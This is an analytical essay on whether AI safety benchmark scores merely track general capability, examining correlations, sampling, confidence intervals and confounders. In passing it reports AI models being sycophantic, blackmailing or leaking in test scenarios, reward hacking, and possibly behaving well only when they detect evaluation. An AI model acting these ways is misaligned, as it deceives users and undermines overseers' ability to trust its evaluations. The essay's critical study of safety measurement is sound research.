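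The group describes differential progress in two ways that can give different answers. In one place, it is a technical improvement that disproportionately improves safety relative to a system's other attributes. In another, the group says safety research should improve safety beyond the standard course of development. If ordinary scaling adds 2 points of safety for every 10 points of capability, and a new training method adds 10 of each, the method adds 8 more points of safety than scaling would for the same capability gain. But it doesn't improve safety more than capability, so it meets only the second description. The second description is more useful because it compares the method with what would have happened without it.

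A developer who announces a safer model could be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

A valid test is enough to show that a model is safer in one respect. If the model makes fewer prescription errors, it is safer in that respect, however strongly the test's scores correlate with general capability.

Showing that safety work caused the improvement requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, ideally between two copies of one model, only one of which received the safety training. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, describes results of roughly this kind, in which safety fine-tuning cut agents' vulnerability by substantially more than growth in general capability would predict. Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule of holding the model constant would last, because researchers have ignored such rules before when a metric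 became popular. That is a reason to enforce the rule, but a correlation across different models is still not a good substitute for comparing copies of the same model.

The claim that total risk has fallen is much harder to support. Capability gains that reduce accidents also help people who want to do harm. In the 2024 sample, more capable models had worse safety scores on WMDP's chemistry (correlation −0.81), cybersecurity (−0.86) and biology questions because they answered more of them correctly. Ren and colleagues use these figures against the view that capability improves every property of a model and so makes AI safer overall.

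Total risk can rise even without misuse. A model that fails on 1% of a million tasks fails 10,000 times. If its successor fails half as often but people trust it with five million tasks, it fails 25,000 times, and some of the new tasks will be more dangerous. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released, but was also more capable, used more autonomously and better at working around restrictions. The model's system card added that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk so far. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recounts Anthropic's analogy that a careful, experienced mountaineering guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because experienced guides lead harder climbs.

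Concordia AI, which monitors models from 15 developers, reported a similar divergence in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. Over the year to autumn 2025, the highest risk index it recorded rose by 31% for cyberattacks and 50% for loss of control. Models that reason at length before answering were far more capable than others but about equally safe.

This point about total risk also applies to differential progress. A six-point gain on a safety test may be far too small to offset the harm a more capable model can do if misused. But a safety gain that comes from capability always brings that added danger, whereas a developer can sometimes apply a safety technique without making the model more capable.

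Ren and colleagues' rule that developers should claim improved safety only where they have made differential progress is therefore too strict in one way. It would stop a developer from truthfully reporting that a new model makes fewer prescription errors. A better rule would allow the report but require the developer to say how much of the improvement came with general capability, and to make no wider claim about risk based on it.

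### How successful safety training can create the correlation

Safety training can itself make a safety score rise with capability. Suppose three models, from least to most capable, refuse 40%, 35% and 30% of harmful requests before safety training, because the more capable ones are better at following any instruction. A developer then trains all three to refuse such requests. The more capable models learn to do so more reliably, so the refusal rates become 60%, 75% and 90%, and the correlation with capability goes from −1 to 1. All of the improvement came from safety training, but to anyone who saw only the trained models, the scores would appear to improve with capability alone.

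In the conference version, Ren and colleagues write that reinforcement learning from human feedback linked lower toxicity to model scale, which pretraining and simpler fine-tuning had struggled to do. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The paper's own data include a clear example from a test of refusing to assist in cyberattacks, where the correlation with capability is −0.25 for base models and 0.55 for chat models. On direct requests for harmful content, the correlations range from −0.54 to −0.41 for base models and from −0.37 to 0.24 for chat models, depending on the type of harm. But on another part of the same cybersecurity suite, the correlation falls from −0.43 for base models to −0.90 for chat models.

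They therefore call a high correlation on a meaningful safety metric "a good outcome", and end by recommending that new benchmarks have low correlations with capability and that new safety methods raise those correlations. These recommendations are compatible because they apply at successive stages. Researchers choose a problem that scaling does not solve, find a method that makes it shrink as models grow, and then move on to another problem. Khoja expressed the same ideal in the LessWrong discussion, hoping for training recipes that tie every safety property to capability.

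On this view, a safety benchmark could have a 0.8 correlation with general capability either because the problem never needed safety research or because safety research has already succeeded. A ban on advertising gains on such benchmarks as safety progress would treat both cases the same, and would take the most credit from the researchers who had contributed most.

Comparing base and chat models helps to show whether past safety training explains a benchmark's correlation with capability, although chat training teaches much besides safety. For TruthfulQA, the correlation is already 0.70 among base models and rises only to 0.81 among chat models. For ETHICS, it is high in both groups. Past success in safety training is therefore not the main explanation for either correlation. Khoja also said that the differences between base and chat models were smaller and less consistent than the group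 had expected. The paradox is real, but in the 2024 data it affects tests of refusal much more than tests of truth or moral judgement.

The cause of a correlation matters for predicting whether it will last. Measles is rare in many rich countries because they vaccinate, so it would be a mistake to conclude that wealth alone prevents measles and stop vaccinating. Similarly, if refusal rises with capability because developers keep applying a training method, it will keep rising only while they apply it. A LessWrong reader, shash42, pointed out that WMDP's negative correlation could turn positive if developers begin to remove hazardous knowledge from their best models. Khoja agreed that the correlations do not show a fixed link between capability and a safety property.

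### Can researchers leave correlated problems to scaling?

The argument for leaving aside problems that shrink as models become more capable is that there are few safety researchers, and capability will improve whatever they do. Working on such a problem brings a solution slightly sooner, so researchers may achieve more by working on problems that would otherwise never be solved. adamk and colleagues add that this scarcity could soon matter more. If AI systems come to do most AI research, there may be little computing power set aside for safety, and it would be a waste to use it on goals roughly equivalent to making models more intelligent.

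It is sensible to use correlations with capability to choose where to look first, and Khoja defended them as a practical starting point for that purpose. But a rank correlation does not contain the information needed to support the stronger claim that safety researchers can leave correlated problems alone.

A rank correlation between capability and safety doesn't show how large a safety problem is or when it will be solved. Suppose models fail 10% of the time and an application needs a failure rate of 0.1%. If each generation of models halves the rate, the seventh generation will meet the requirement. If each generation cuts it by a fifth, it will take 21 generations, and people will keep using the models in the meantime. The rank correlation is exactly 1 in both cases.

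Improvement with capability also doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that makes no mistakes on a 1,000-question test could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At a million requests a day, that would be about 3,000 failures daily. Two models can both score 100% on the test and still have very different failure rates. Ren and colleagues concede part of this in the conference version, writing that some tasks with high correlations will improve with scale without being completely solved, and that continued work on those tasks is justified.

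The computer scientist Boaz Barak directly defends such work in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory. He writes that models have become more aligned as they have grown more capable, on several measures, including how well they comply with their developers' specifications. But he thinks the improvement is too slow for the rising stakes, and says that dishonesty, adversarial robustness and reward hacking (earning a high training score without doing the intended task) remain problems. His own research aims to steepen the "alignment line", so that a given gain in capability brings a larger gain in alignment. He also argues against waiting for AI systems to solve alignment, because people will keep deploying them in higher-stakes settings in the meantime. The first of the *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an earlier post on the same blog, is that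 AI safety will not be solved on its own.

The graphs are sketches of Barak's intuitions, as the title indicates, so they are not evidence that alignment improves at any particular rate. But the aim of steepening the line still reveals a problem with using rank correlation to set priorities. Rank correlation ignores the size of an improvement, so a research programme could fully achieve this aim without changing the correlation.

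*The Sweet Lesson*, a LessWrong post whose title plays on Sutton's essay, proposes that methods for making AI safe should improve with more compute. In debate, for example, AI assistants argue against each other, and a longer, deeper debate should give more confidence that they are honest. In AI control, one team tries to defeat a set of safeguards that another team defends, and a longer contest gives a better estimate of how likely an AI system is to defeat them. In a footnote, the post distinguishes its proposal about solutions from Ren and colleagues' argument about choosing problems that scaling has not already solved.

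The two positions are compatible, but *The Sweet Lesson* shows that the phrase "scaling will solve it" leaves out work that training a larger model doesn't do. Someone has to invent the debate procedure, establish that its results become more trustworthy as it runs longer, and use compute to run it. One comment under the post gives an example from human-feedback training, where developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. If they optimise a model hard against those predictions, the predicted quality keeps rising while the true quality eventually falls. According to the comment, the gap is smaller when the reward model is larger, so more compute helps here only if it goes to the reward model.

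A correlation with capability is a reasonable argument for giving a safety problem lower priority when benchmark scores are already close to what users need, are improving quickly, and would keep improving without special effort. Ren and colleagues' correlations cannot show that any of these conditions holds, so researchers have to check them separately for each problem.

### The sycophancy forecast

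adamk and colleagues made a prediction that tests this way of thinking. They observed that TruthfulQA had correlated less with scale among weaker models and that the correlation had grown as models improved. In a footnote, they called it reasonable to expect the same of sycophancy, which was then getting worse with capability.

They expected an established trend to reverse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces it to early work by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. No study here repeats the 2024 test on current models and correlates the scores with capability, but several measure related behaviour.

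In the largest study, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about everyday choices with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat. Some prompts were neutral ("Is Luna the better choice?") and others invited agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). Older models tended to agree more when the prompt ended in "right?", and newer ones agreed less. Agreement rose by 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and fell by 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol, a 2026 model. Within six model families, the average rank correlation between release order and resistance to "right?" was 0.50. Since newer models are usually more capable, this looks like the reversal that adamk and colleagues predicted.

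The resistance is narrow. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models, including those that resisted "right?" most strongly. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less than at baseline when the prompt ended in "right?" but 14 points more when it ended in "maybe?". The trend also depends on the wording of the neutral question. With "Should I go with Luna?" as the baseline, the correlation with release order drops to 0.11 and is not statistically significant. A benchmark that only compared "right?" with the original neutral question would show sycophancy falling with each generation, although the same models still agree with users who state their preference in another way.

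Other measurements do not show a consistent trend with capability either:

- In Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, a score of 20 means that a model's expressed belief in a claim moves about a fifth as far as the user's. Among the leading models of August 2026, scores in conversation ran from 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. All 18 models tested did worse when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, and Fable 5's score rose to 19.
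- *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compared six models under pressure from false claims and found no sign that more capable ones resisted better. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave in 18% of the time and GPT-4.1 13%, partly because GPT-4.1 already accepted so many statements as true that it had little room to agree more.
- *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found the opposite for small open models that score pictures of fantasy characters. Size and resistance to sycophancy correlated at 0.96, although the reported significance level implies a sample of only six models.

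The forecast has come true for some models and some phrasings, but there has been no general reversal like the one seen on TruthfulQA. This weakens the case for using the history of one safety problem to predict the future of another.

Where sycophancy has declined, scaling may not be the reason. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) followed 13 versions of open models through successive stages of training. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. But abandoning a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models and present in every version with further training. Some sycophancy therefore comes from how developers train models to converse.

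Developers can also train against sycophancy. Parikh tested four openly documented training pipelines and found no resistance to "right?" at any stage, which is consistent with newer commercial models having had additional training that the open ones lacked. After withdrawing an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI added a training signal against sycophancy. Parikh does not name a cause, since release date, capability and training methods all changed together. But if such training is responsible, the correlation began to improve because developers worked on sycophancy, and a decision in 2024 to rely on scaling to fix it would have removed the cause of the improvement.

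## How much do the results depend on which models are sampled?

A benchmark's capability correlation is calculated over a particular set of models. If another reasonable set would give a very different number, a claim that the benchmark is correlated or uncorrelated with capability has to specify the models. Ren and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version of their paper that the correlations depend on the models used and on the benchmarks behind the capability score. Their tables show that the choice of models matters little for some benchmarks and can reverse the result for others.

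### Base models and chat models

In the longer version of the paper by Ren and colleagues, each chat model has a matching base model of the same family and size, so the two groups have nearly the same developers and sizes and differ mainly in training. The table shows these results alongside those for chat models in the conference version.

| Benchmark | Base models, longer version | Chat models, longer version | Chat models, conference version |
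|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Sycophancy | −0.66 | −0.67 | −0.73 |
| WMDP biosecurity | −0.93 | −0.88 | −0.87 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 0.31 | −0.37 | 0.29 |
| CrowS-Pairs | −0.32 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| CyberSecEval 2, MITRE | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | −0.66 | −0.18 | not given |
| MACHIAVELLI, power-seeking | −0.54 | −0.46 | 0.46 |

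A safety benchmark's correlation with general capability can differ between base and chat models. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, whose text does not contain the answer, more capable base models did better and more capable chat models did worse. The pattern was reversed on CrowS-Pairs, a test of American social stereotypes. The correlation also changed sign on the MITRE part of CyberSecEval 2, which measures refusal to help with cyberattacks. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, it stayed negative but became much weaker.

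The changes on the two refusal tests fit the explanation that developers had trained the chat models to refuse. HarmBench covers six types of harm, and each type of request was made in four ways, one direct and three using a jailbreak. In all 24 combinations, the correlation is higher for chat models than for base models. The same models appear in each combination, so the 24 results are not independent, but the pattern is too regular to dismiss. No similar explanation fits the results on the two social bias benchmarks, where the correlations moved in opposite directions.

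Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 0.40, and some benchmarks fall above or below that threshold depending on whether base or chat models are sampled. When models write their own answers to TruthfulQA, the correlation between capability and truthfulness is 0.75 for base models and 0.33 for chat models. For IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, the correlation with capability is 0.17 for base models and 0.58 for chat models.

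The claim that base models give similar results is fair for the benchmarks with the strongest correlations, including ETHICS, QuALITY and WMDP, but it poorly describes those with weak or moderate correlations, which include most of the benchmarks the paper recommends as less open to safetywashing.

### Differences between the two versions of the paper

The conference version lists 22 chat models, leaving out four that are in the longer version: Mixtral 8x22B (which has the highest capability score there), DBRX (third-highest), Falcon 180B (sixth-highest) and the smallest Qwen 1.5 (lowest). However, a chart in the conference version shows all 26 models, so the list may be incomplete. The conference version's capability score also combines 14 benchmarks instead of 12.

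Most results for chat models barely differ between the two versions, but the correlation for BBQ's ambiguous questions falls from 0.29 to −0.37. The four added models cannot explain the whole drop. If the other 22 models kept their scores, the correlation would fall only to about −0.2 even in the most extreme case, with the three highly capable new models ranked last on safety and the tiny Qwen model ranked first. Something else must have changed too. It could be the metric, since BBQ has both an accuracy score and a bias score, as Desai and colleagues note. But the correlation for base models hardly moved (0.25 in one version and 0.31 in the other), so a new metric would have to have affected chat models far more than base models.

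For MACHIAVELLI, the opposite signs probably come from the scoring direction, not the models. Another MACHIAVELLI score, utility, also has correlations of nearly equal size and opposite sign, 0.48 in the conference version and −0.50 in the longer one. Both versions describe the scores as negated, the conference version in a chart and the longer one in a note, so it is unclear which is right.

The conference version also has some inconsistent correlations. For one HarmBench category of direct requests, its table gives −0.42 for base models and 0.24 for chat models, while a chart gives −0.51 and 0.08. Ren and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible cause is that the correlations were computed on slightly different sets of models.

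Ren and colleagues' tests of image classifiers show more clearly how the choice of models can change a result. Adversarial training can make a classifier harder to fool by training it on images altered to mislead it. In the longer version, they test more than 60 classifiers, with adversarial training ranging from very weak to strong, and find a correlation of −0.42 between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack. In the conference version, they include only classifiers trained against fairly large alterations and describe a strong, apparently positive correlation.

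Both results can be correct. Stronger adversarial training tends to make a classifier more robust but less accurate on ordinary images, so the two scores will tend to be negatively correlated in a sample that mixes training strengths. Among classifiers trained at similar strength, the scores can be positively correlated.

### How uncertain is a correlation from 26 models?

Even if the 26 chat models were a random draw from a large population of models, another draw would give different correlations. The tables in the two versions of the paper give no confidence intervals, but readers can calculate approximate ones. The usual method converts the correlation ρ to a scale on which its errors are roughly symmetrical (the Fisher transformation):

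z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)).

For rank correlations, the statisticians Douglas Bonett and Thomas Wright proposed the standard error

SE = √((1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3)),

where n is the number of models. The 95% interval runs from z − 1.96 × SE to z + 1.96 × SE, and the last step is to convert both ends back to correlations.

For an observed correlation of 0.40 across 26 models, z is 0.424 and the standard error is √(1.08/23), or 0.217. The interval for z runs from −0.001 to 0.848, which corresponds to correlations from 0.00 to 0.69. A benchmark exactly at the cutoff between "low" and "not low" could therefore be unrelated to capability, or correlate with it as strongly as two typical capability benchmarks correlate with each other.

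| Benchmark (chat models) | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.60 to 0.93 |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.53 to 0.91 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 | −0.12 to 0.61 |
| GCG jailbreaks | −0.28 | −0.61 to 0.12 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 | −0.67 to 0.03 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.85 to −0.34 |
| WMDP biosecurity | −0.88 | −0.95 to −0.70 |

At least the signs of the strong correlations hold up under this check, so more capable models in a population like this one would do better on ETHICS and MT-Bench and would agree with users more. The estimates are too imprecise for finer comparisons. MT-Bench's interval includes both 0.675 and 0.815, the two figures Ren and colleagues offer as yardsticks, so we cannot tell from these data whether MT-Bench correlates with capability as strongly as SAT mathematics correlates with ACT mathematics.

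The weak correlations are much less informative. The correlation for CrowS-Pairs is classed as low, but its interval reaches 0.61. The interval for GCG jailbreaks is just as wide, but its upper end is only 0.12, so we can be fairly confident that resistance to these attacks does not rise strongly with capability.

The same arithmetic weakens the evidence from base and chat models. If the two groups were independent samples, the changes on BBQ, CrowS-Pairs, MITRE and HarmBench's direct requests would each be about two standard errors. In a comparison of dozens of benchmarks, a few changes of that size are likely by chance. The reversals on BBQ and CrowS-Pairs may therefore have little to do with chat training. Even if they occurred by chance, the correlations would be no more reliable for classifying those benchmarks than if training had reversed them.

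Small samples can be very misleading. The correlation between R-Judge's specificity and MMLU fell from 0.85 to 0.16 when Wang and colleagues increased their sample from nine models to 20. Across seven models, specificity also seemed to trade off against scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether an AI agent will carry out harmful tasks. That correlation was −0.64, but it was 0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so a study of seven models could easily have reported a strong relationship where the larger sample showed none.

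### Many of the models come from the same developer

The intervals above assume that each model is a separate piece of evidence. Eight of the 26 chat models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, and five are versions of Llama. The sample comes from only eight developers. Models in a family share much of their training data and methods, so one unusual decision at Alibaba could affect the safety scores of all eight Qwen models.

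In the worst case, each developer's models would provide no more information than a single model. The sample would then be equivalent to eight models, and an observed correlation of 0.79 would have an interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.97, though the formula is only a rough guide with so few models. The true loss of information is probably smaller, because models in a family differ greatly in size. The Qwen 1.5 chat models, for example, have capability scores from −7.56 to 2.46.

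Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in a correlation by resampling developers instead of models. They draw developers at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the correlation using all the models from each one drawn. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Wang and colleagues did this for AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, which correlate at 0.72 across 19 models after an adjustment for capability. Resampling developers gives an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Treating the 19 models as independent would give about 0.34 to 0.90, which understates the uncertainty. Desai and colleagues similarly resampled whole model families, and their 53 models came from 31 families.

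A simpler check is to leave out one developer's models at a time. In the study by Wang and colleagues, R-Judge's balanced accuracy correlates with MMLU at 0.71, and at between 0.66 and 0.82 when any one developer is removed. The correlation between AgentHarm and R-Judge's specificity is 0.02 with every developer included, but ranges from −0.22 to 0.39 when one is removed. As in the 2024 results, the weak correlation is less stable than the strong one.

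Individual models can matter as well. Suppose 26 models rank in the same order on capability and safety, and then the least capable one moves to the top of the safety ranking. The correlation drops from 1 to 0.78. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour under reinforcement learning, checks for this problem. In one of its three test environments, which involves political questions, leaving out a single model could reduce the correlation with model size to 0.12 and with capability to 0.10. The result for size relied heavily on one 13-billion-parameter Llama model, and the result for capability on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model.

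More data points do not help if they come from the same few models. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports results for 100 combinations of ten leading models and ten languages. Across them, accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU has a raw correlation of 0.47 with resistance to attacks. After the researchers removed the average for each model and each language, the correlation was 0.03, so there was almost no sign that models resisted attacks better in the languages where they were unusually accurate. The 100 combinations therefore provide much less evidence about capability than 100 separate models would.

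### A narrow range of capability hides the relationship

A correlation also depends on how widely the models differ in capability. Number ten invented models from 1 to 10 in rising order of capability, and suppose their places on a safety test, from least to most safe, are

2, 1, 4, 3, 5, 8, 10, 6, 9, 7.

The squared differences between the two sets of places add up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180/990 = 0.82. Among only the five most capable models, the places on the safety test are 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. The squared differences then add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.30. Nearly all of the original correlation came from the weak models all doing worse on the safety test than the strong ones.

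Statisticians call this range restriction. For ordinary correlations, if the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation in the narrower group is

uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²),

where u is the standard deviation of capability in the narrower group divided by that in the full group. In the 2024 sample, 14 chat models have capability scores above zero, and their scores vary about 0.48 times as much as those of all 26. By this formula, a correlation of 0.82, like that of ETHICS, would shrink to about 0.57 among those 14.

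The right range of models depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know whether training much larger models will improve a safety score needs a wide range. A company choosing among the current leading models needs to know whether capability predicts safety within that group, where the correlation may be far weaker. The warning about safetywashing applies to an even narrower comparison, between a developer's new model and the one it replaces.

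The sample in the longer version includes models as small as half a billion parameters but omits the most capable ones. Ren and colleagues left closed models out of their main analysis because they had difficulty calculating the probabilities that these models assign to possible answers, and because some of their testing software was incompatible. In an appendix, they gave GPT-4o a capability score and found a clear gap between it and the best open models, but they did not recalculate the safety correlations with it included. The published correlations therefore come from open models, although some of the developers with the most safety results to advertise sold closed ones.

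Safety scores can also have too narrow a range. When Wang and colleagues tested 22 models with a single jailbreak prompt, 11 refused every request, so the test could not rank those 11 against each other. The adjusted correlation with AgentHarm was 0.50. When they averaged results over three kinds of jailbreak, no model had a perfect score and the correlation rose to 0.72. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks from their analysis because the best model on each scored barely higher than the median model.

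### The published sensitivity analysis removes benchmarks

In the conference version, Ren and colleagues say they will analyze how robust the method is to different choices of models and benchmarks. In the leave-one-out analysis that follows, they remove one capability benchmark at a time and recalculate the models' capability scores, but they never leave out a model or a developer.

The researchers also measure how removing a benchmark affects the capability scores, whereas the paper's conclusions depend on the correlations between those scores and the safety benchmarks. Most removals had a negligible or small effect. The largest effect, which they class as medium, came from removing BIG-Bench Hard for chat models. Their charts show the change in each model's score as a percentage, which can exaggerate small shifts because the scores are centred on zero. Falcon 40B and Gemma 7B stood out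 when the researchers removed MATH for base models. In the longer version, those two have scores of −0.28 and −0.40, so even a slight change would be a large percentage.

A separate appendix is more useful because it reports safety correlations. Ren and colleagues replace the general capability score with separate scores for mathematics, knowledge and common sense. The correlation for ETHICS is 0.62 with mathematics, 0.83 with knowledge and 0.85 with common sense. The correlation for sycophancy stays between −0.69 and −0.58. CrowS-Pairs is less stable, at 0.31, −0.02 and 0.36 respectively. The main results do not depend on one kind of capability test, but this analysis does not show whether they depend on the Qwen models.

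### Choosing models to get a low correlation

The recommendation to publish a capability correlation with every new safety benchmark gives benchmark designers a reason to want a low correlation. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, shash42 pointed out that designers could get one by including more models that had received safety interventions.

An invented example shows how easily the choice of models could change the correlation. Six models rank in the same order on capability and on a new safety test, so the rank correlation is 1. The designers then add two small models trained heavily to refuse harmful requests. These are the least capable of the eight but the top two for safety, with the weakest ranked first. The squared differences in rank add up to 98, so the correlation falls to 1 − 588/504, or −0.17. Every score is genuine, and the designers could truthfully report that their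 models vary in size and training.

Someone who wanted to discredit a rival benchmark could raise its correlation with capability by adding very weak models that fail everything. In the earlier example of ten models, the designers could report −0.30 for the leading five, and a critic could report 0.82 for all ten. Both could be acting honestly, because people can sincerely disagree about which models are relevant.

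Adam Khoja replied that correlations make most sense within one model class, meaning models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even within one family. He added that an earlier draft had emphasized this idea more. Restricting correlations to one class would rule out the manipulation in the example, because the two heavily trained models would belong to a different class. The conference version partly applies the idea by separating base models from chat models and suggesting that adversarially trained models could form another class.

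But a narrower class contains fewer models. Qwen 1.5, the largest family in the 2024 sample, has eight chat models, and an interval based on eight models is too wide to be of much use. The class of all chat models is larger, at 26, but eight developers trained them in their own ways. In newer data, the relationship between capability and safety is positive for some developers and negative for others. Khoja's reply identifies the right comparison, but the published correlations don't provide it.

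A fixed list of models would do more to stop benchmark designers from picking models that give the correlation they want. Desai and colleagues have released their results for 53 models and suggest that designers could run a new benchmark on a subset of them. If the designers choose the subset, they can still pick favorable models. They would have much less opportunity to do so if someone else drew up the list before the tests and the correlation were recalculated with each developer's models left out in turn.

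### Do newer models give the same results?

Nobody appears to have repeated the full 2024 analysis on models from 2025 and 2026, using the same safety benchmarks and the same method for building the capability score. But several studies have made measurements similar enough to compare. In all the figures below, higher scores count as safer.

| Study | Models | Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
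|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 21, from 2024–25 | Not blackmailing or leaking | −0.44 |
| Wang and colleagues | 40, after adding models | Not blackmailing or leaking | −0.16 |
| Wang and colleagues | 21, from 2024–25 | Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 |
| Wang and colleagues | 41, after adding models | Resisting jailbreaks | 0.34 |
| *PropensityBench* | Models of 2025 | Avoiding hazardous actions | 0.10 (ordinary) |
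| *XL-SafetyBench* | 10 models in 10 languages | Resisting attacks | 0.47 (ordinary) |

The results on moral knowledge and hazardous abilities depend least on which models are sampled. Desai and colleagues split their models into 27 released before October 2024 and 26 released after, and their findings held in both groups, including the links between capability and benchmarks of ethics and unsafe behaviour. They did not use a capability score, so their findings support the 2024 results but do not exactly replicate them.

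Results for conduct depend heavily on the sample. Wang and colleagues extended their blackmail and leaking scenarios in two stages. The correlation was 0.54 among the six models from the first stage and 0.01 among the 13 from the second. Before the second stage, they predicted that the correlation for all the models together would lie between −0.20 and 0.25, and that its interval would exclude the original −0.44. The combined correlation was −0.16, within the predicted range, but its interval included −0.44. The interval for the change from the original correlation ran from −0.25 to 0.78. The larger sample therefore doesn't prove that the relationship has weakened, but it also gives little reason to trust the original figure.

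When the researchers drew subsets with the same mix of developers as the original sample, the typical correlation was −0.17, so a new mix of developers does not fully explain the difference. Despite the weak correlation, the models' behavior varied widely. Among the more capable ones, the share of decisions in which a model avoided blackmail or leaking ranged from 1% to 100%. *PropensityBench* shows a similar spread among highly rated models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most prone to hazardous actions and Claude 4 Sonnet much less prone.

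The correlation with general capability may have changed most for jailbreak benchmarks. In 2024 the correlations for chat models were between −0.43 and −0.28, depending on the attack. In the expanded sample of Wang and colleagues, the correlation is 0.34, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.60. The two studies used different prompts, capability measures and models, so comparing them cannot show how much of the change is real. But if developers have been giving their most capable models the most effective refusal training, that would tend to raise the correlation, and the 2024 figures would be a poor guide to current models.

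## Is capability the cause, or scale, training method and release date?

A larger and more varied sample of models would give a more precise correlation, but it would not explain why the correlation exists. Models that do well on capability tests also tend to be newer, to come from richer developers and to have had more safety training. If those differences raise safety scores, they are confounders, and the scores will rise with capability across models even if capability itself does nothing for safety.

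Commenting on the summary by adamk and colleagues, the LessWrong reader shash42 argued that a positive correlation could arise because more capable models generally came out later, when developers could draw on more safety research. In that case, the correlation mostly reflects how AI development has gone so far and is weak evidence about the benchmark.

Khoja conceded that the correlations are not causal and said the group does not claim they will persist in models that are more capable or use new safety techniques.

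This concession matters because the warning about safetywashing is itself a causal claim, namely that making a model more capable will raise its safety score. Ren and colleagues also use causal language when they write that compute "alone accounts for strong correlations in many cases". Comparing different developers' models provides only indirect evidence for either claim.

### How a correlation with capability can arise

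Several causal paths lead to the same correlation:

- **Capability raises the score.** A model that reads better misjudges fewer of the situations in ETHICS.
- **Money raises both.** A company that can afford a very large training run can also afford more safety staff, human feedback and testing.
- **Time raises both.** Later models benefit from better training methods and from more published safety research.
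- **One stage of training teaches both.** Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), describes reinforcement learning as the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, and also to be honest and harmless. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer.
- **Test questions leak into training data.** Larger and newer models usually train on more text, which may include the answers to old benchmarks. Ren and colleagues mention leakage as a possible explanation for the high correlation of TruthfulQA.
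- **Capable models recognise tests.** A model may behave well only when it detects that someone is evaluating it.

Capability can also make safety training more effective, so that neither has much effect without the other.

If developers put the most safety effort into their most capable models, that effort should push correlations upwards, so it cannot explain the strongly negative results. More capable chat models did worse on WMDP biosecurity (−0.88) and sycophancy (−0.67), and without the extra effort those correlations would probably have been even more negative. The objection applies to the positive correlations, which are the ones that could mislead people about progress.

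### A trend that reverses within each developer

In this invented example, developer B has stronger models than developer A and does far more safety training.

| Developer | Capability | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50 |
| A | 2 | 48 |
| A | 3 | 46 |
| B | 4 | 80 |
| B | 5 | 78 |
| B | 6 | 76 |

Within each developer, every step up in capability costs two points of safety, so the rank correlation is −1. To pool the six models, rank them from least to most safe. In order of capability, their places are 3, 2, 1, 6, 5 and 4. The squared differences add up to 16, so

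ρ = 1 − (6 × 16) / (6 × 35) = 0.54.

The scores follow two parallel lines, 52 − 2 × capability for A and 88 − 2 × capability for B. Each step of capability lowers the score by 2 points, and B's safety training adds 36 points at any level of capability. A straight line fitted to all six models would instead rise by about 7.3 points per step. A reader who saw only the pooled correlation would therefore mistake the benefit of B's training for a benefit of capability.

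Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It matters for safetywashing because a developer normally compares a new model with its own previous one. If developer A released a more capable model, that model would score lower on safety than its predecessor, so A would have no safety improvement to advertise. Confounding can also hide a real safety benefit of capability if the developer with the strongest models neglects safety.

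Real data contain milder versions of the problem, such as the *XL-SafetyBench* correlation that almost vanished after adjustment for differences between models and languages.

### How strong would the confounder have to be?

A possible confounder is not necessarily a strong one. Suppose that safety effort is the only reason why capability and a safety score move together. If the relationships are roughly straight lines, then

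correlation(capability, safety) = correlation(capability, effort) × correlation(effort, safety).

Neither factor on the right can exceed 1, so each must be at least as large as the correlation they are meant to explain. To account for the 0.82 correlation between ETHICS scores and capability, effort would have to correlate at 0.82 or more with both. If those two correlations were equal, each would be about 0.91.

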